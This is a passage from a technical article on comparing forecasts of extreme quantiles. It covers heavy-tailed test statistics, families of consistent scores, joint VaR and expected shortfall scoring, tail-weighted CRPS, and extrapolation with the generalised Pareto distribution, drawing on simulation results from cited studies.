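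This protection reduces power, and Coelho's confidence sequence needed about two to three times as many observations as the Diebold-Mariano test to reach the same power. On seven real series with 99% intervals, typically with more than 10,000 forecasts each, the sequence found a significant difference for 18% of the pairs of methods, compared with 54% for the Diebold-Mariano test. When Coelho applied both procedures to the first half of each series, the confidence sequence produced 15 significant results, and all had the same sign in the second half. The Diebold-Mariano test produced 49, of which 90% had the same sign. Most of its extra findings were therefore probably right, but an evaluator has to decide how much the wrong ones matter.

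Conditional tests might expose a model that fails only in turbulent markets, a failure that an average over all days can hide. However, dividing two or three exceedances between calm and turbulent periods leaves even fewer in each. Coelho's simulations don't include a conditional test.

The normal approximation can fail even with many exceedances. The gap between two forecasts limits their score difference, but forecasts that follow volatility can be very far apart in a crisis, so the score differences may have infinite variance. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) shows that the Diebold-Mariano statistic then doesn't become normal, however long the sample. In the paper's simulations with skewed, very heavy-tailed data, a nominal 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis about 70% of the time, with both 1,000 and 100,000 observations. With somewhat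 lighter tails (a Pareto exponent of 1.5), it rejected a true null 16–18% of the time.

The proposed remedy is subsampling, which computes the statistic on many shorter stretches of the series and takes the critical values from the resulting distribution. With an exponent of 1.5, the rejection rate was 8.3% for 1,000 observations and 5.6% for 10,000. In the most extreme case, it was still 50% for 1,000 observations.

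Frederiksen and colleagues then compared ten VaR methods for the South Korean won at level 0.95, using 6,333 daily returns from 2000 to 2025. By the ordinary test, one GARCH-based method was significantly better than each of the other nine. With subsampling, it was no longer significantly better than three simple methods that report a quantile of the last 125, 250 or 500 returns. Against the 500-day version, the test statistic was 5.23, within the subsampled limits of −2.09 and 6.29. The 500-day method scored worse in about 86% of the largest score differences, so the comparison still depended heavily on a few extreme days, even though returns would have exceeded a correct 0.95 forecast on about 317 days.

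## Does another proper score rank extreme quantile forecasts better?

The skewed test statistics in the last section come from the quantile score, but many other proper scores would also reward forecasters for reporting their 0.99 quantile honestly. Some weight the exceedances differently, and others also score other forecasts, such as the expected shortfall or the whole upper tail.

### The family of consistent quantile scores

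Take any increasing function g, apply it to both the forecast and the outcome, and compute the quantile score of the results:

- (1 − τ)(g(q) − g(y)) when y is at or below q,
- τ(g(y) − g(q)) when y is above q.

This score is consistent too, because an increasing function keeps values in the same order. If 99% of outcomes are at or below Q, then 99% of the transformed outcomes are at or below g(Q). Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015) explain in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* that, apart from technical conditions, every consistent score for a quantile has this form. Choosing g(t) = t gives the ordinary quantile score.

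The function g determines how much a gap between two forecasts counts. Suppose two methods forecast 100 and 110 at one site, and 1,000 and 1,100 at another. The second gap counts ten times as much as the first with g(t) = t, a hundred times as much with g(t) = t², about three times as much with g(t) = √t, and the same amount with g(t) = log t.

The logarithm requires positive forecasts, but outcomes can be zero or less. If an outcome is below both forecasts, g(y) cancels from the score difference, so the evaluator can replace the outcome with any positive number below both forecasts. The logarithm can also keep the expected score finite when tails are extremely heavy. A Pareto outcome with an exponent of 1 or less has an infinite expected quantile score, but its logarithm follows an exponential distribution, which has a finite mean.

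For two constant forecasts a and b with no observation between them, g can't change the ranking. The counting rule from earlier becomes

(g(b) − g(a)) × [n(1 − τ) − k],

so g changes the size of the total difference but never its sign. Nor does it reduce the number of exceedances needed to detect a small constant error. The transformation multiplies the error Δ by the slope of g at the quantile and divides the tail hazard h by the same slope, which leaves the product hΔ in the sample-size formula unchanged.

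The choice of score matters more when forecasts vary. In the earlier example of 200 calm and 50 turbulent days, the gap between the forecasts was five times as large on turbulent days. If both forecasts are proportional to volatility, the ordinary score gives those 50 days so much weight that the year is only as informative as 140 equally weighted days. A score based on squared forecasts reduces this to 67 days, one based on their square roots raises it to 216, and one based on their logarithms weights all 250 days equally.

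### Simulated power within the family

Bauer compared three members of the family, based on the square root, the value itself and the square, with signs kept for negative returns. The competing forecast again comes from the normal model whose 0.99 VaR is 12% too low.

| Function g | Volatility | Power, 2,500 days | Wrong-direction rejections, 251 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root | Constant | 15.3% | 3.7% |
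| Value itself | Constant | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Square | Constant | 14.3% | 3.8% |
| Square root | Changing | 14.1% | 6.1% |
| Value itself | Changing | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Square | Changing | 0.8% | 14.8% |

The three scores perform almost identically when volatility is constant, as the counting rule suggests. When volatility changes, the square weights turbulent days so heavily that the test has almost no power, even after ten years.

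Bauer concludes that there is no uniform pattern across the three functions, which is true when all levels are considered. At level 0.90 with changing volatility, the square had the most power in one-year samples (33%, against 24% for the square root) but the least in ten-year samples (62% against 76%). But at level 0.99, the square root never had less power than the other two in these comparisons. Its advantage there is small in practice, since it still failed to detect the normal model in six out of seven ten-year samples. All the 0.99 comparisons with changing volatility also used rivals that tend to understate the risk, so they don't show how the three functions compare when a rival overstates it.

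### When two imperfect forecasts swap ranks

Changing g can also reverse the ranking in expected scores, and more data cannot correct this. *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts* (Patton, 2019) shows that it can happen when models are misspecified, when their parameters contain estimation error, or when neither forecaster's information includes all of the other's. The ranking does not depend on g if both forecasters make ideal use of their information and one knows everything the other knows, but few real comparisons meet those conditions. *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance* (2018) notes that organisers of surveys and contests often encourage forecasters to use different information, and therefore looks for other conditions under which one forecast ranks ahead under every consistent score.

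Suppose half of all days are calm and half are turbulent, and outcomes are exponential with mean 1 on calm days and mean 5 on turbulent days. At level 0.99, forecaster A's quantile forecast is 30% too high on calm days and correct on turbulent days. Forecaster B's is correct on calm days and 20% too high on turbulent days.

| Forecaster | Excess score, g(t) = t | Excess score, g(t) = ln t |
|---|---|---|
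| A: 30% too high on calm days | 0.0032 | 0.00058 |
| B: 20% too high on turbulent days | 0.0080 | 0.00031 |

A ranks first under the ordinary score because its absolute errors are smaller, and B ranks first under the logarithm because its relative errors are smaller. Neither ranking is a mistake. A bank that holds reserves in dollars has reason to use the ordinary score, and an evaluator who cares equally about every day's relative error has reason to use the logarithm.

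Someone who doesn't want to choose g can check many choices at once. Ehm and colleagues show that every score in the family is a weighted sum of simple scores, each tied to a threshold θ. The simple score gives a penalty of 1 − τ if the forecast is above θ but the outcome is not, τ if the outcome is above θ but the forecast is not, and 0 otherwise. It suits someone who has to decide whether to prepare for an outcome above θ. If one forecast has the lower average penalty at every threshold, it is better under every g. A Murphy diagram plots these averages against θ.

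A Murphy diagram is very noisy at level 0.99. Two forecasts get different simple scores only on days when θ lies between them, so each point of the curve depends on even fewer exceedances than the ordinary score does. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy in the Presence of a Loss Function Shape Parameter* (Barendse and Patton, 2020) develops formal tests for comparisons across a range of scores, including Murphy diagrams, and reports good power in samples of realistic size. A test at 0.99 would still rely on only two or three expected exceedances a year.

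An evaluator who is free to choose g could also use that choice to pick the winner after seeing the data. *Order-Sensitivity and Equivariance of Scoring Functions* (2017) therefore recommends fixing the score before looking at the data and disclosing it to the forecasters.

### Scoring VaR and expected shortfall together

Scores that evaluate VaR and expected shortfall together use the size of an exceedance, which the scores discussed so far hardly do. Expected shortfall has no consistent score of its own, but Fissler and Ziegel published a class of consistent scores for the pair in 2016.

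Bauer uses three of them. The simplest to write down comes from a distribution called the asymmetric Laplace. For a VaR forecast v, an expected shortfall forecast e and a loss y, and leaving out a constant, it is

[v + max(y − v, 0)/(1 − τ)]/e + ln e.

The expression in brackets is Rockafellar and Uryasev's function. Its expected value, r, is lowest when v is the true VaR, and that minimum is the true expected shortfall. The joint score has the expected value r/e + ln e, which is lowest when e equals r. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting the true VaR and the true expected shortfall.

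In the $1,000,000 portfolio example, the true VaR at level 0.99 is 2.65 standard deviations of daily returns, and the true expected shortfall is 3.69. The normal model gives 2.33 and 2.67, so its VaR is only 12% too low but its expected shortfall is 28% too low. Under the quantile score, any loss above both VaR forecasts, whatever its size, cancels the normal model's lead from 99 quiet days. Under the joint score, a loss of 3 standard deviations cancels the lead from about 90 quiet days, and a loss of 6 cancels the lead from about 275.

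Bauer's tests at level 0.99 with constant volatility gave these results. The second joint score is a slightly adjusted version of one that Fissler and Ziegel proposed.

| Score | Result | 251 days | 500 days | 1,000 days | 2,500 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile score | Power | 0.9% | 2.3% | 5.4% | 15.2% |
| | Wrong direction | 3.8% | 3.8% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Joint, Laplace | Power | 0.6% | 2.4% | 8.1% | 31.5% |
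| | Wrong direction | 7.0% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Joint, Fissler-Ziegel | Power | 0.5% | 2.2% | 8.3% | 36.1% |
| | Wrong direction | 8.6% | 4.3% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

The Fissler-Ziegel score more than doubled the power with ten years of data, but with one year it more than doubled the wrong-direction rejections. Both effects probably occur because the joint scores give the most weight to very large losses, which a ten-year sample is likely to contain and a one-year sample often lacks. When a sample has no such losses, the model with the lower expected shortfall looks better.

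The gain in long samples also depends on how the rival forecast is wrong. Against a forecaster who reported the 0.98 quantile of the true distribution as the 0.99 quantile, the power with 2,500 observations was 51.1% for the Fissler-Ziegel score and 51.7% for the quantile score. The VaR and the expected shortfall of that distribution are both about a fifth lower at level 0.98 than at 0.99, so the expected shortfall forecast adds little evidence beyond the VaR forecast. The normal model is easier to detect because its expected shortfall is much further off than its VaR.

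At level 0.975, the normal model's VaR is almost exactly right, but its expected shortfall is 17% too low, and the Fissler-Ziegel score detected this error in 23% of ten-year samples. In those samples the score correctly judges the pair of forecasts, but it can't show that one VaR is better than the other. A method with the worse quantile forecast can win a joint comparison if its expected shortfall forecast is good enough. Methods that forecast only a quantile can't be scored this way.

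### Averaging over high levels

Averaging the quantile score over several levels also uses more of the tail. The average is proper because the true quantile has the best expected score at each level. *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (Zens and Bijak, 2026) uses such a score for monthly asylum applications in the 27 EU countries, integrating over levels from 0.90 to 0.999 with a 16-level approximation. The levels are high because underestimating arrivals can overwhelm reception centres, whereas overestimating them mainly means paying for empty beds.

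The study compared 57 models on 100 one-month-ahead forecasts per country. The benchmark treated countries separately and assumed constant shock volatility. On average across countries, the best model improved on it by about 23% on the upper-tail score, 25% on the quantile score at 0.95 and 10% on the CRPS. The best model depended on the score. Models in which the volatility of a country's own shocks varies over time came first in 25 countries under the CRPS, but in only 18 under the upper-tail score.

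These gains are probably somewhat exaggerated, because each was measured on the same 100 forecasts used to pick the best of 57 models. They also give little information about level 0.99, because correct forecasts should have only one exceedance on average over 100 months at that level, compared with ten at 0.90 and 0.1 at 0.999.

The highest levels also contribute little to the average score. For an exponential outcome and a perfect forecaster, levels from 0.90 to 0.95 contribute 69% of the expected upper-tail score, and levels above 0.99 only about 2%. Dividing each level's score by 1 − τ before averaging would raise the share from levels above 0.99 to 15%. It would also give more weight to the levels with the fewest exceedances.

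### Tail-weighted CRPS

The plain CRPS averages over all levels, so it is even less informative about the tail. For an exponential outcome, levels above 0.99 contribute only about 0.1% of the expected CRPS. Two methods could therefore give very different forecasts of the 0.99 quantile and have almost the same CRPS.

A tail-weighted version starts from another formula for the CRPS. For each value x, it compares F(x), the forecast probability that the outcome is at or below x, with what happened:

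CRPS = ∫ [F(x) − 1(y ≤ x)]² dx,

where 1(y ≤ x) is one if the outcome was at or below x and zero otherwise. The weighted version multiplies the square by a weight w(x), for example one above a threshold u and zero below it. The score remains proper because the weight depends on x and not on the outcome. Multiplying the finished score by a weight for the outcome would bring back the forecaster's dilemma.

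The weighted score evaluates the forecast probability of exceeding each high value, so it requires a full forecast of the tail. It also has the problem of quiet samples, since the forecast with the thinner tail scores better whenever every observation is below u. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin, 2024) mentions adding the plain CRPS or lowering the threshold as remedies. Both use observations from outside the far tail, which makes the score less specific to it.

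The same researchers also study the censored likelihood score, a version of the logarithmic score for the tail. If the outcome y is at or below the threshold u, the score is −ln F(u), where F is the forecast distribution function. If y is above u, the score is −ln f(y), where f is the forecast density. The score depends on both the number and the size of the tail events, but it requires a density, which not every forecasting method provides.

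### Large and small sites

Pooling forecasts from many places adds tail events, but the places with the largest outcomes dominate the average score. If outcomes and forecasts at one station are five times as large as at another, the same relative error makes both the quantile score and the CRPS five times as large. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues argue that this is usually undesirable for rainfall, because infrastructure in each area is built for local conditions and accuracy is equally important everywhere.

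A common answer is to divide each site's score by the score of a reference method. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues warn that the resulting "skill scores" are often improper, even when the original score is proper. They propose a scaled version of the tail-weighted CRPS instead. Let X and X′ be independent random draws from the forecast distribution, and count distances only above the threshold u. With the sign chosen so that lower is better, the score is

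E[distance from X to y] / E[distance from X to X′] + ½ ln E[distance from X to X′].

The first term measures the forecast's distance from the outcome relative to the forecast's own spread. On its own, it would reward forecasters for exaggerating the spread, but the second term removes that incentive. The score is "locally tail-scale invariant", meaning that among outcomes above the threshold, a small relative error has the same expected penalty at a site with large values as at one with small values. The censored likelihood score also has this property. For forecasts of a single quantile, setting g(t) = ln t has a similar effect.

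The researchers illustrated the difference with annual maximum water levels in the Great Lakes. The fitted scale parameter, which measures how much the maxima vary, was 0.395 for Lake Michigan-Huron and 0.175 for Lake Superior. They simulated 1,000 pairs of 100-year records and scored two models. Model A had the correct scale parameter for Michigan-Huron but one that was 50% too large for Superior. Model B was correct for Superior and 50% too large for Michigan-Huron. A score that treats the lakes equally should rank each model first about half the time. The tail-weighted CRPS ranked A first much more often, because A's error was at the lake with less variation. The scaled version was close to even, except at high thresholds, where the lakes' different tail shapes affected the ranking.

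Equal weighting can also increase power. In another simulation of 1,000 series with 1,000 observations each, a test on the scaled CRPS detected exaggerated forecasts more often than a test on the plain CRPS. The plain CRPS lost power when the scale of the outcomes varied more between observations, but the scaled version didn't. For the same reason, the square root did better than the square in Bauer's simulations with changing volatility.

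The results on real data were less clear. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues compared four models of annual maximum rainfall at 685 stations in the northeastern United States, each with at least 60 years of records. The Gumbel model assumes a fairly light tail. The other three estimate how heavy the tail is, and two of them also include a trend linked to temperature. The table shows the published scores with their signs reversed, so lower is better. The threshold for the three tail scores is the 0.99 quantile of the annual maxima.

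| Model | Plain CRPS | Tail-weighted CRPS | Scaled tail-weighted CRPS | Censored likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | 0.483 | 0.010178 | 1.531 | 0.0903 |
| Heavier tail, no trend | 0.481 | 0.010201 | −0.893 | 0.0856 |
| Trend in location | 0.473 | 0.010199 | −0.906 | 0.0850 |
| Trend in frequency | 0.472 | 0.010195 | −0.901 | 0.0847 |

The tail-weighted CRPS ranks the Gumbel model first, by about 0.2%, but the other three scores rank it last. At very high thresholds, only the censored likelihood score still showed significant differences. Each station has about one annual maximum above its threshold, and the several hundred across all stations were too few for either form of the weighted CRPS to show such differences. The censored likelihood ranking is the most trustworthy here, and it agrees with the plain CRPS ranking.

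The large gap in the scaled score probably reflects how it treats forecasts with thin tails. It penalises them heavily when an outcome exceeds the threshold, because it divides by their very small spread, but rewards them when outcomes stay below it. If the forecast probability above the threshold is already small, halving it improves the scaled score by about 0.35 on every observation below the threshold, however small the probability becomes, whereas the gain in the unscaled score shrinks towards zero.

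Scaling can also change a ranking at less extreme values. At thresholds of 15 and 30 micrograms per cubic metre, the tail-weighted CRPS ranked one model of particle pollution in northern Italy above another, and the scaled version reversed the order. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues accept that scale dependence is sometimes useful but think this is rare for extremes. Banking may be an exception, because a million-dollar shortfall costs a bank the same whether markets are calm or turbulent.

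### Quiet samples under every score

If no outcome reaches the tail, all these scores favour the forecast that puts less risk there. A quantile score with any g favours the lower quantile, the joint scores usually favour the lower pair, and the tail-weighted scores favour the smaller probability above the threshold. Changing the score can balance the weight of different days and sites, and it can use forecasts of expected shortfall or other levels to expose errors that don't show at the 0.99 quantile, but it can't replace missing exceedances. With one year of data at level 0.99, none of the six scores Bauer tested detected the normal model in more than 1.4% of samples, and each significantly favoured that model more often than the true one.

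## Can less extreme quantiles stand in for those the data hardly reach?

An evaluator who can't get more exceedances at level 0.99 can instead score each method's forecasts of a lower quantile, such as the 0.90 quantile, and assume that the method that does best there also does best at 0.99. This can greatly increase power, as Bauer's tests at the two levels showed.

Scores at 0.90 measure only the forecasts at 0.90, so the evaluator needs a reason, usually from a model of the tail, to expect the same ranking at 0.99.

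### Extrapolating with the generalised Pareto distribution

The usual model is the generalised Pareto distribution (GPD). The forecaster picks a threshold u that is high but still has a fair number of observations above it. For an outcome above u, the GPD gives the probability that it exceeds u by more than x as

(1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. The tail is heavy when ξ is positive and ends at a finite maximum when ξ is negative. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes the exponential e^(−x/σ). A theorem from the 1970s justifies the model. As *Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* explains, under mild conditions the distribution of the amounts by which values exceed u approaches a GPD as u rises, and no other non-trivial limit is possible.

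If a share ζ of outcomes lies above u, the quantile at level τ is approximately

u + (σ/ξ) × [(ζ/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1],

or u + σ ln(ζ/(1 − τ)) when ξ is zero. Suppose 5% of outcomes lie above a threshold of 10, and σ is 1. The table shows the quantiles for three values of the tail index.

| Tail index ξ | 0.99 quantile | 0.999 quantile | 0.9999 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.6 | 13.9 | 16.2 |
| 0.25 | 12.0 | 16.6 | 24.9 |
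| 0.5 | 12.5 | 22.1 | 52.7 |

At level 0.99 the highest forecast is 7% above the lowest, but at 0.9999 it is more than three times the lowest. An evaluator choosing between these tails at a level the data reach therefore has to detect small differences between the forecasts.

The fit also depends on the threshold. A low threshold brings in outcomes that don't follow a GPD, which biases the fit, and a high one leaves few observations, which makes the fit noisy. Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, warn that estimates of high quantiles can be very sensitive to this choice.

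*Gradient boosting for extreme quantile regression* distinguishes "intermediate" levels, where the expected number of exceedances, n(1 − τ), grows without limit as the sample grows, from "extreme" levels, where it stays bounded. The quantile score works at intermediate levels but "degenerates" at extreme ones, so the researchers chose their method's settings by the GPD's negative log-likelihood on all the amounts above an intermediate threshold. They acknowledge that this measure has no clear relationship with the extreme quantile, although it worked well in their simulations.

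*Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) comes closer to testing extrapolation. It fits a GPD above one threshold and uses leave-one-out cross-validation to check the predictions above a threshold at least as high.

### Making the easier task equally hard

Lowering the level alone can make the test too easy, because a method can be good at estimating quantiles within the range of the data but poor at extrapolating beyond it. With 7,500 observations, a forecaster can estimate the 0.99 quantile directly from the data, since about 75 observations lie above it. At level 1 − 1/15,000, the expected number above the quantile is 0.5, so the forecaster has to extrapolate.

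Gandy and colleagues therefore shrink the training sample along with the level. Let n be the full sample size and τ the target level. They look for a training size n′ and a lower level τ′ that meet two conditions:

- n′(1 − τ′) = n(1 − τ), so the expected number of exceedances in training is the same as in the original task,
- (n − n′)(1 − τ′) = a, so the rest of the sample should contain a chosen number a of exceedances for testing.

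Adding the two equations gives n(1 − τ′) = n(1 − τ) + a, and therefore

τ′ = τ − a/n and n′ = n / [1 + a/(n(1 − τ))].

For n = 7,500 and τ = 1 − 1/15,000, the researchers used four values of a.

| Test exceedances a | Training observations | Level τ′ | Expected exceedances in the whole sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 0.99980 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 0.99967 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 833 | 0.99940 | 4.5 |
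| 8 | 441 | 0.99887 | 8.5 |

With a = 8, they split the sample into 17 parts, fit every candidate on one part, score its forecasts on the other 16, and repeat this for each part. Ordinary cross-validation instead fits on most of the data and tests on the rest. They average the scores over all parts and all four values of a, pick the candidate with the best average, and fit it to the full sample to forecast at the original level. We call this the small-training method.

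The 17 rounds don't supply 17 times the evidence, because they reuse the same 8.5 expected exceedances. The gain over 0.5 is still considerable.

The alternative, the large-training method, fits on 16 of the 17 parts and scores on the one left out. The same condition on training exceedances then lowers the level only slightly, from 0.999933 to 0.999929. On average, each test part contains only 1/32 of an exceedance, and all 17 together contain about 0.53. So the method's main advantage over the plain quantile score must be that it scores forecasts on data not used for fitting.

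Both methods need a large sample. For a bank's 250 days at level 0.99, a = 8 gives a level of 0.958 and 60 training days. For fifty annual maxima, the same a gives a level of 0.83 and three years of training data, which is far too few for a GPD. The methods also assume that all observations come from one distribution. The researchers leave it to future work to handle forecasts that vary with weather or volatility.

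### What the simulations found

The root mean squared errors given earlier for this simulation (473 for the plain quantile score, 283 for a random pick and 143 for the median forecast) come from a 2020 draft by Gandy and colleagues, who also reported 125 for the small-training method and 140 for the large-training method. They revised the simulation in 2021, and most of the numbers changed.

Ten of the twenty candidates fit the GPD to a fixed number of the largest observations, from 3 to 150, and the other ten fit it to all observations above a fixed percentile, from the 98th to the 99.96th. The revision adds the sample quantile, which at this level is the largest observation. The table gives the revised errors over 1,000 samples from each distribution.

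| Distribution | Plain score | Small-training | Large-training | Median forecast | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPD, bounded tail (ξ = −0.5) | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| GPD, exponential tail (ξ = 0) | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| GPD, heavy tail (ξ = 0.5) | 586 | 69 | 113 | 134 | 169 |
| Half uniform, half heavy tail | 231 | 87 | 93 | 87 | 119 |
| 99% uniform, 1% heavy tail | 25 | 412 | 62 | 17 | 322 |
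| Mixture of two heavy tails | 231 | 97 | 99 | 108 | 113 |
| Gamma | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

(For the half-uniform case, one of the paper's tables prints 31 for the plain score. Another has 231, which agrees with the results for each list of ten candidates.)

The paper describes the random pick as the worst option, but in its results the plain score did worse than a random pick in five of the seven cases, and the random pick did best for the gamma distribution.

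For the heavy GPD tail, the small-training method cut the error to about an eighth of the plain score's. The exact ratio isn't reliable, because a few samples with enormous observations can dominate the plain score's error. The method's advantage over the median is also uncertain. Its error was 69 against the median's 134 in the revision, but 125 against 143 in the draft. The median requires no scoring and did about as well as or better than the small-training method in three of the seven cases, so it is a serious alternative for someone who needs a forecast rather than a ranking.

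The choice of method made a large difference in two applications. The first was forecasting the busiest second of traffic to expect in two days on a computer network at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The plain score selected a forecast of 689 gigabytes, the large-training method 1,008 and the small-training method 2,071. The second was forecasting the 150-year daily rainfall at a Californian station, where the large-training method selected a forecast 48% higher than the plain score did. The paper gives these two forecasts as 2,727 and 1,847 millimetres, but the figures are probably in tenths of a millimetre, the unit of the source archive. The true quantiles are unknown, so neither example shows which method selected the best forecast.

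### When only 1% of the data come from the tail

The small-training method failed badly on one distribution, in which 99% of outcomes were uniform between 0 and 10 and 1% came from a heavy tail that started at 10. The true quantile is about 32. The method's error was 412, compared with 25 for the plain score. In the draft, these errors were 506 and 34.

A full sample of 7,500 contains about 75 values from the heavy tail, but a training part of 441 contains only four or five. On the training part, a candidate that uses the largest 150 observations fits a GPD almost entirely to uniform values, and one that uses everything above the 98th percentile has about nine observations. The performance of either candidate on 441 observations is a poor guide to its performance on 7,500. The lower level, 0.99887, is well inside the heavy tail, so it wasn't the problem.

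The quality of the candidate fits can explain at most part of the plain score's success. Gandy and colleagues attribute that success to the candidates being "reasonably well fitted", because they had at least 75 tail values in the full sample. But a random pick among them had an error of 322, so some must have been very poor. The plain score probably avoided those because it favours forecasts near the largest observation, which happens to be a tolerable forecast in this case.

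The revised figure of 412 is doubtful. When the small-training method chose from each list of ten candidates separately, its errors were 29 and 13. Its choice from the combined list must be one of the two candidates it chose from the separate lists or the sample maximum, and none of these should produce an error near 412 on the same samples. The draft shows the same failure without this inconsistency, since its errors for the two lists are 589 and 26.

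The researchers report that the small-training method did best again when 5% of the data came from the heavy tail. Each training part of 441 values had about 22 from the tail. The method therefore needs the tail to be visible even in its smallest training samples.

### Betting against an extrapolation

Another approach tests whether a gambler could profit from a model's errors on only the few largest observations. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2025), in *Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing*, used it in their winning entry to the data challenge of the 2025 Extreme Value Analysis conference.

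The data were the four runs mentioned earlier, each with 165 years of simulated rainfall at 25 locations. According to *Regression modeling of multivariate precipitation extremes under regular variation* (2026), which comes from another entry, the organisers picked these four at random from 50 runs and withheld the other 46. They also converted the amounts to an invented unit, the Leadbetter, to disguise the location. The teams had to estimate how many times each of three extreme events occurs per run. Target 1, for example, was a day with more than 1.7 Leadbetters at all 25 locations. Across the four runs, two of the events never happened and the third happened once.

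De Vilmarest and Wintenberger reduced each target to a single daily series, adjusted it for the season, and fitted a GPD with ξ fixed at zero. They still had to choose the threshold. With 240,900 days of data, a threshold at the 0.9 quantile leaves about 24,000 days above it, and one at the 0.9995 quantile leaves about 120. They scored each candidate threshold as follows:

1. Fit the model above the threshold and simulate one sample from it, with as many values as there are observed days above the threshold.
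2. Pair the K largest simulated values with the K largest observed ones, and go through the pairs from the smallest to the largest.
3. Before each pair, let a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 bet on whether the simulated value will be higher or lower than the observed one.
4. After the last pair, record the gambler's wealth. The threshold that leaves the gambler with the least wealth wins.

Let e be the simulated value minus the observed one. Each pair multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + (γ − ½)e, where a γ above ½ is a bet on "higher". The gambler starts at γ = ½, which stakes nothing, and then leans towards whichever side would have paid so far. More precisely, γ is A/(A + B), where A is the wealth of someone who has always bet fully on "higher" and B that of someone who has always bet fully on "lower". It follows that the gambler's wealth is always the average of A and B. For three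 pairs it equals

1 + (e₁e₂ + e₁e₃ + e₂e₃)/4.

If all three simulated values are 0.5 too high, or all three are 0.5 too low, the gambler ends with 1.19, so a model with consistent errors gets a bad score, as intended. But errors of +0.5, −0.5 and 0 leave the gambler with 0.94, which is a better score for the model than the 1 it would get by matching all three observations exactly. The rule therefore rewards errors with unpredictable signs, which are not necessarily small errors.

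The test is based on martingales, processes whose expected next value equals their present value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. If the wealth is a martingale and can't go below zero, it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 would therefore be strong evidence against the model, but with constant errors of 0.5 it takes at least 14 pairs. De Vilmarest and Wintenberger used three, a number they chose arbitrarily and admit gives no robust theoretical guarantee. They calculate that three pairs can reject a model only if all its errors have the same sign and exceed 0.5, and even then only at a significance level of 50%.

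The game also isn't quite fair when the model is correct. If the third-largest simulated value is above the observed one, the second-largest probably is too, because each sorted value equals the one before it plus an increment. The errors therefore tend to share a sign by chance. For a correct exponential model with a mean excess of 1, the gambler's expected wealth after three pairs is 1.72, whereas a fair game would keep it at 1.

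In the challenge, the 0.9995 quantile clearly scored best as the threshold for Target 2. The score hardly varied for Target 3, and the team used 0.9995 there as well. For Target 1, 0.9 or 0.995 scored best, but the team distrusted this after looking at plots of the model's quantiles against the observed ones, and chose 0.999. This gave an estimate of 0.12 events per run, when the true frequency was 0.24. A threshold at 0.995 would have given 0.26 and one at 0.9 would have given 0.22, and either would have put them first on that target. They now think they misread the plots because the largest observation is on average higher than the quantile it's plotted against.

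This result is encouraging for the betting score, but it comes from one contest with three targets. The scores depended strongly on whether K was 3 or 5, and each used a single simulated sample, so another sample might have given a different threshold the best score. The team also credits its win partly to matching its estimates and intervals to the contest's coarse scoring. According to *Extrapolating into the Extremes with Minimum Distance Estimation*, a team that fitted a GPD to the same data in a quite different way won the preliminary round against ten others.

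### When the ranking carries over

All these substitutes can fail even with unlimited data, because the best method at one level need not be the best at another. In Bauer's static design, for example, returns follow a heavy-tailed t distribution with unit variance. One forecaster again uses the normal model with the correct variance, while the other uses the correct t distribution but underestimates volatility by 10%.

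| Level | True quantile | Normal model | Correct shape, low volatility | Better expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.08 | 18% too high | 10% too low | Correct shape |
| 0.95 | 1.51 | 9% too high | 10% too low | Normal |
| 0.975 | 1.96 | 0.2% too low | 10% too low | Normal |
| 0.99 | 2.65 | 12% too low | 10% too low | Correct shape |
| 0.999 | 5.07 | 39% too low | 10% too low | Correct shape |

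An evaluator who used level 0.95 or 0.975 in place of 0.99 would pick the wrong model, and more data would make that choice look more certain. An evaluator who used level 0.90 would pick the right model, but only because the normal forecast is too high at that level, whereas at 0.99 it is too low.

In a comparison on real forecasts, the ranking of methods at a lower level only partly predicted their ranking at higher ones. *Existence and consistency of weighted maximum likelihood estimator for extreme quantile regression* (2026) tested four methods at seven levels from 0.8 to 0.9999. It measured how many standard errors separated the number of outcomes below the forecasts from the expected number. The method that ranked first at 0.9 also ranked first at every higher level, but the one that ranked second at 0.9 was last from 0.99 onwards. The evidence is weak because all four methods were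 far off. A correct forecast would have an average error below 1 on this measure, but the best method's was 10.5 at level 0.9 and 39 at 0.99.

Using a lower quantile is easiest to defend when the methods differ in something that shifts all high quantiles together, such as their estimates of volatility or of the season's effect on rainfall. The 10% error in volatility, for example, shows up at every level in the table. A lower quantile is hardest to defend when the methods differ in tail shape, because that difference may be invisible or reversed at the lower level. To compare tail shapes this way, the evaluator has to assume that outcomes above the lower level already follow a single GPD, with the same tail index all the way to the target, and that each method has enough of those outcomes to fit the GPD.

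The farther apart the levels are, the more the comparison depends on this assumption. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 reduces the exceedance probability by a factor of 5. In the simulation with 7,500 observations, it falls by a factor of 17 from the lowest test level to the target. In the 2025 challenge, Target 1 had a daily probability of about 4 in a million, 250 times smaller than the exceedance probability of the threshold the team used. Data from the lower levels can't confirm that nothing changes between those levels and the target. If ordinary fronts bring most of a region's heavy rain but rare tropical storms set its records, a method can rank first on rain from fronts even if its fit contains almost no information about the storms.

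## Can any proper score tell one far tail from another?

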